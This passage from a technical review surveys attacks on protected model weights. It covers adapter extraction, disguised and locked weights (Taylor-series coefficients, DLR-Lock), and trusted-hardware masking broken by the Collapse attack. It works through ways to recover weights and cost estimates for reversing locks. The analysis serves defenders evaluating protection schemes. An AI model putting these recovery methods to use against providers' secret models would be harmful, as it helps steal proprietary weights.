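where the first two terms reward accuracy and KL measures how much the adapters' predicted probabilities differ. A larger λ makes the two disagree more. On the bird task with the same base, the defence reduced the accuracy of an older attack, KnockoffNets, from 70.90% to 20.78%. It was much less effective against StolenLoRA-DSL, whose accuracy fell by 9.63%. An attacker might weaken the defence further by sending each picture several times and averaging the answers, though this would use up more queries.

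None of these attacks copies a secret base model. Wang and colleagues also trained a near-perfect replica on the victim's own training data, starting from a different base model. The replica resembled the victim more closely on pictures from the victim's task than on general web photographs, where the two base models still behaved differently. If a customer fine-tunes a provider's secret model and offers the result to the public, an attack of this kind would mainly threaten the customer's investment in the adapter.

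## Giving the customer disguised or locked weights

A merged download gives the customer a working model and its exact weights. Researchers have tried to separate the two by releasing a complete model whose weights are disguised or hard to train further. A customer who runs such a model on its own machine can still distil a copy from it. The provider can't count the queries, and it can't withhold probabilities unless trusted hardware controls the output. At best, most of these schemes protect the original weights or make the model hard to fine-tune.

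The simplest disguise uses the rescaling symmetry described earlier, which can make the weights so lopsided that gradient descent works poorly on them, without changing the outputs. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, tried this on a product of two 64 × 64 matrices, dividing one by 100 and multiplying the other by 100. Plain gradient descent failed at all three learning rates tested, while Adam succeeded at all three, though more slowly. A customer who notices the imbalance can also undo it by rescaling the weights.

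### Weights as Taylor series

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, proposed a disguise that also makes the model slow. In a feedforward part, one matrix produces a number z for each hidden neuron, an activation function is applied to z plus a bias b, and a second matrix multiplies the result by outgoing weights. The provider releases the first matrix unchanged. It replaces each protected outgoing weight w with the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near a chosen point z₀:

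w·Act(z + b) ≈ θ₀ + θ₁(z − z₀) + θ₂(z − z₀)² + …, where θₙ = w·Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b)/n!

Here Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of the activation function. The customer receives z₀ and the coefficients, but not w or b. More terms make the model more accurate but slower. Llama-3-8B matched its original accuracy with terms up to the fourth power, and took 4.3 times as long per token. Mistral-7B needed the eighth power and took 8.7 times as long. The customer is supposed to try the slow model on its private data and then ask the provider for the real weights.

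Wang and colleagues say the scheme prevents LoRA fine-tuning because LoRA needs the original weights, but this is doubtful. A Taylor series has gradients like any other smooth function, and the attention matrices are released unchanged, so a customer could probably train adapters on those. The experiments did not test this.

To test whether a customer could rebuild the protected weights, Wang and colleagues replaced all 1.31 billion of them in Llama-3-8B with random numbers and trained the model to reproduce the original's outputs. The retrained model had a perplexity above 250 on Wikipedia text, compared with 12.72 for the original.

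This attack was too weak to support the claim that the weights are safe. It made one pass through 35,600 web texts in batches of 64, or about 556 steps, with a learning rate that fell steadily from 0.00001 to zero. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so a typical weight could have moved by only about 0.003 in total. Random starting weights are often about 0.02 in size, so most would have ended up close to where they began, whatever the data.

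In another test, the attacker fine-tuned the randomised model on question-answering data. Mistral-7B then scored 12% on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%. A score that far below guessing suggests something went wrong with the attack.

Neither test used the coefficients, but the formulas suggest that the customer could recover the weights from them. Suppose the activation function is SiLU, w is 6 and z₀ + b is 0. SiLU's first two derivatives at zero are both 0.5, so θ₁ = 6 × 0.5 = 3 and θ₂ = 6 × 0.5/2 = 1.5. Both coefficients contain w as a factor, so their ratio depends only on z₀ + b. The customer can search for the value of z₀ + b that gives a ratio of 2, using the other coefficients to choose if several values fit. Dividing θ₁ by the first derivative at that value gives w = 3/0.5 = 6.

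The calculation is even easier for Llama and Mistral because their feedforward parts have no biases. The customer already knows z₀, so they can recover each weight with one division. Rounding would limit the precision, and nobody appears to have tried the calculation on a real model. But it contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that recovering the weights is theoretically infeasible.

### A model that is cheap to run and expensive to train

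Sakamoto and colleagues' method, DLR-Lock, uses a difference between running a model and training it, and doesn't rely on hiding how the disguise works. A computer that only runs a model can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. During training, the computer has to keep them for the gradient calculation or compute them again.

DLR-Lock replaces each feedforward part with a long chain of thin layers:

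hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢUᵢσ(Vᵢ norm(hᵢ)).

The matrix Vᵢ shrinks the vector to a few numbers, σ is an activation function, Uᵢ expands the result back to full size, and αᵢ is a learned number. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small public language model, the vectors have 1,024 numbers and each layer of the chain shrinks them to 32. A chain of 141 such layers has about as many weights as the feedforward part it replaces. Ordinary training would have to store about 3,100 numbers per token for each layer, or 440,000 for the whole chain.

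To build the lock, the provider first trains each chain separately to imitate the original feedforward part, then trains all the chains together until the locked model's outputs match the original's. The rest of the model doesn't change, so a customer of the locked Qwen3-0.6B still receives about 333 million of the original 596 million weights.

Fine-tuning is allowed but takes more computing resources, for honest customers too. An attacker can save memory by recomputing activations, but this adds about a third to the arithmetic. Freezing the chains doesn't avoid the overhead, since gradients for earlier layers still have to pass through them. LoRA has the same problem, and no learning rate made it match fine-tuning of the unlocked model.

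Locking also slowed learning per token. On Wikipedia text, the locked Qwen3-0.6B needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best loss as the unlocked version needed to reach the same loss. Including recomputation, the locked version needed 6.4 times as much arithmetic.

The effect was smaller on models that Sakamoto and colleagues trained themselves, and it varied by task. The table shows how much more the locked version of their 8-billion-weight model needed than the unlocked one to reach a target. The target was the locked model's final loss for the first three tasks and 90% accuracy for sentiment classification.

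| Task | Training data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 2.4× | 40× |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.6× | 28× |
| Program code | 1.6× | 27× |
| Sentiment classification | 0.9× | 15× |

The times overstate the protection, because they come from unoptimised code that also slows down the locked model's ordinary forward calculation.

Locking also makes the model worse and slower for honest customers. It lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 73.0% to 58.1%. With optimised code, the locked model took 22% longer to process a 32,000-token text, and 2.35 times as long to process the same amount of text in 1,024-token pieces.

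### Undoing the lock

A customer could avoid the recurring extra computation by reversing the procedure and training an ordinary feedforward part to imitate each chain. This gives a replica that takes as little compute to fine-tune as the original, though it doesn't recover the original weights. One attacker could do this once and share the replica. Sakamoto and colleagues consider this reverse distillation the most important attack on their scheme.

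To find the most efficient way to lock Qwen3-0.6B, they tried many combinations of training lengths for the two phases and plotted the best quality reached with each amount of compute. The best results always included some separate training of the chains. They made the same kind of comparison for reverse distillation and report that recovery takes about as much compute as locking.

That is not much money for a model this small. The standard locking run took 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take about four hours and cost about $13 at the processor speed and price assumed earlier for distilling an emulator. If cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, an 8-billion-weight model would cost about $170. Real runs would use the processor less efficiently, and larger models would probably need more text as well. Even so, a provider that can afford locking should assume that a competitor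 can afford to reverse it.

The lock's main mechanism also does little to hinder this attack. The attacker only has to run the chains forwards and train ordinary parts, whereas the provider had to calculate gradients through every chain in the second phase. With equally good code, reversing the lock might therefore take less time than creating it.

Sakamoto and colleagues argue that the provider has another advantage, because efficient recovery needs text similar to the data used to train or lock the model. Their own experiments suggest this helps the provider only partly. They had no access to Qwen3's training data and locked the model using Nemotron-CC, a public collection of web text. With a longer second phase, the locked Qwen3-0.6B matched the original's perplexity of 21.5 on Wikipedia text.

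The standard lock preserved knowledge less well, lowering the same model's MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8% and Qwen3-8B's by more. A mismatch between the two collections of text may be one cause, though the larger model also received less training relative to its size. An attacker with only public text might also recover fluent language more easily than facts.

### Masked weights and a trusted chip

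A different approach uses the kind of trusted hardware in which Huang and colleagues hid complete blocks. This hardware is too slow to run a whole language model, so an ordinary graphics processor does the large matrix multiplications with masked weights, and the trusted hardware corrects the results.

Suppose a secret matrix W has columns (2, −1) and (1, 3). The trusted hardware multiplies the first column by 10 and the second by 0.5, then swaps them, so the graphics processor receives (0.5, 1.5) and (20, −10). For the input (1, 1), the graphics processor returns (2, 10). The trusted hardware swaps these numbers back and divides them by 10 and 0.5, which gives (1, 4), the correct output of W.

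The masked columns still point in their original directions, since (20, −10) is 10 times (2, −1). If the provider made its secret model by fine-tuning a public one, an attacker can easily match the masked columns to the public ones. For example, a public column (2.1, −0.9) points in nearly the same direction as the masked column (20, −10).

Some designs therefore add a second matrix to W. A completely random one would hide W well, but the trusted hardware would then have to subtract its effect, which takes as much work as the original multiplication. Practical masks change only a few entries (a sparse mask) or have low rank, like a LoRA adapter. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the weight masks in seven published schemes are all special cases of

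W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ,

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a reordering of columns. These schemes let a customer run a model that the provider has already fine-tuned. Zhou and colleagues did not study whether the customer could train it further.

### The Collapse attack

Their attack, Collapse, assumes that the attacker owns the device, knows the public base model and can label a small amount of data by querying the secret one. It also records several masked versions of each matrix, because many schemes change their masks regularly. The attack has three stages:

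1. The attacker finds out which columns in different versions match. Suppose the low-rank masks have rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions. If the two sets come from the same columns of W, the combined 64 columns have rank 32 + 2 + 2 = 36. If one column differs, the rank is 37. The attacker swaps columns until the sets match, then uses similar tests to pair up individual columns.
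2. With four aligned versions, the attacker works out the directions that the low-rank masks added and subtracts them.
3. The attacker compares the remaining columns with the public model to find their original order and approximate lengths. It replaces entries that look masked with the public model's values, then fine-tunes the result on at most 1% as much data as the provider used.

On a version of BERT-Base trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Collapse matched every column and recovered the low-rank masks with 99.97% similarity. It also located the sparse mask with a score of 99.29%, which accounts for both missed entries and false alarms. These figures measure only how well the attack identified the masks. The recovered weights may not all be exact, because the lengths and some entries came from the public model or from fine-tuning.

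Changing the masks more often can make this attack easier, because each change gives the attacker another version to compare. But in these experiments, the sparse mask stayed the same while the others changed.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent. The attacker without the masked weights fine-tunes the public model on the same small dataset. The attacker with full access has the secret weights themselves.

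| Model and task | Without masked weights | Collapse, older masks combined | Collapse, new mask | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, photographs | 68.4 | 90.6 | 53.4 | 90.4 |
| BERT-Base, sentence pairs | 45.8 | 83.7 | 35.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sentiment | 51.2 | 92.4 | 66.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sentence pairs | 72.4 | 89.3 | 74.7 | 91.4 |

Collapse almost completely defeated the older masks, but the model it recovered was a fine-tuned version of one whose original weights were public. If the base model were secret too, the first two stages could still remove the low-rank masks, but the attacker would have no original weights to compare the columns with in the third. That case matters most to a provider with an entirely private model, and Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

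Their proposed replacement mixes columns instead of just rescaling and reordering them. In the small example, the graphics processor might receive (2, −1) + 2·(1, 3) = (4, 5), which points in neither original direction. The scheme mixes rows too. The trusted hardware can still undo the mixing with little computation, because each mixed column combines only two originals. In a prototype, one BERT block took about 0.9 seconds, roughly the same as with older masks. The graphics processor's calculations took only about 5 milliseconds of that.

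Against the new mask, Collapse averaged 62.2% over nine tests, about the same as an attacker without the masked weights. Zhou and colleagues say this result applies only to the attack they tested, which they did not adapt to the new mask, and they don't claim the scheme is secure in general.

The individual scores support their caution. On photographs, Collapse scored 15 points below the baseline, so the attacker would have done better to ignore the masked weights. The mask misled this attack, but the result doesn't show that it removed all useful information. On sentiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack scored almost 16 points above the baseline.

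### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Masking schemes have often withstood their designers' own attacks and then failed against later ones. The ArrowCloak paper broke permutation and scaling masks with an attack called ArrowMatch, then proposed a combined mask to resist it. The LoRO paper attacked permutation, scaling and sparse masks before proposing a low-rank mask. Collapse later defeated both ArrowCloak and LoRO. A defence's success against only its designers' attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will withstand later ones.

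A better test gives the attacker full knowledge of the method and keeps only the random choices or keys secret. Sakamoto and colleagues adopt this rule, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. They also count the effort of searching for good training settings as part of the attack, noting that simple changes to such settings have broken earlier defences against harmful fine-tuning.

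Researchers should also check that an attack can succeed before they treat its failure as evidence. Wang and colleagues could have protected only a few weights, confirmed that their distillation recovered them, and then protected more until it failed. Zhou and colleagues did have such a check, since Collapse worked on the older masks. But Collapse looks for columns whose directions have survived, and the new mask was designed to change those directions. A fairer test would use an attacker who searches for mixtures of the public model's columns and rows, which Zhou and colleagues leave to future work.
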